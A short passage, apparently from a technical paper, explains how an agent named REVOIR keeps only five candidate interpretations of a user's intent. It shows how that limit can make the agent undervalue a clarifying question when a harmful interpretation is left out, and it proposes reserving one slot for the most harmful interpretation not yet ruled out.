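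A short list of intents can cause a larger error, even for a risk-neutral user. REVOIR prompts its language model for the most plausible interpretations and keeps five. If "she still needs these files" isn't among them, the agent assigns no probability to a mistake and values the question at zero instead of 5. Changing how the agent averages outcomes wouldn't help, because the bad outcome is missing from the calculation. A designer could reserve one of the five places for the most harmful interpretation that the agent hasn't ruled out, weighted by how often it occurs.
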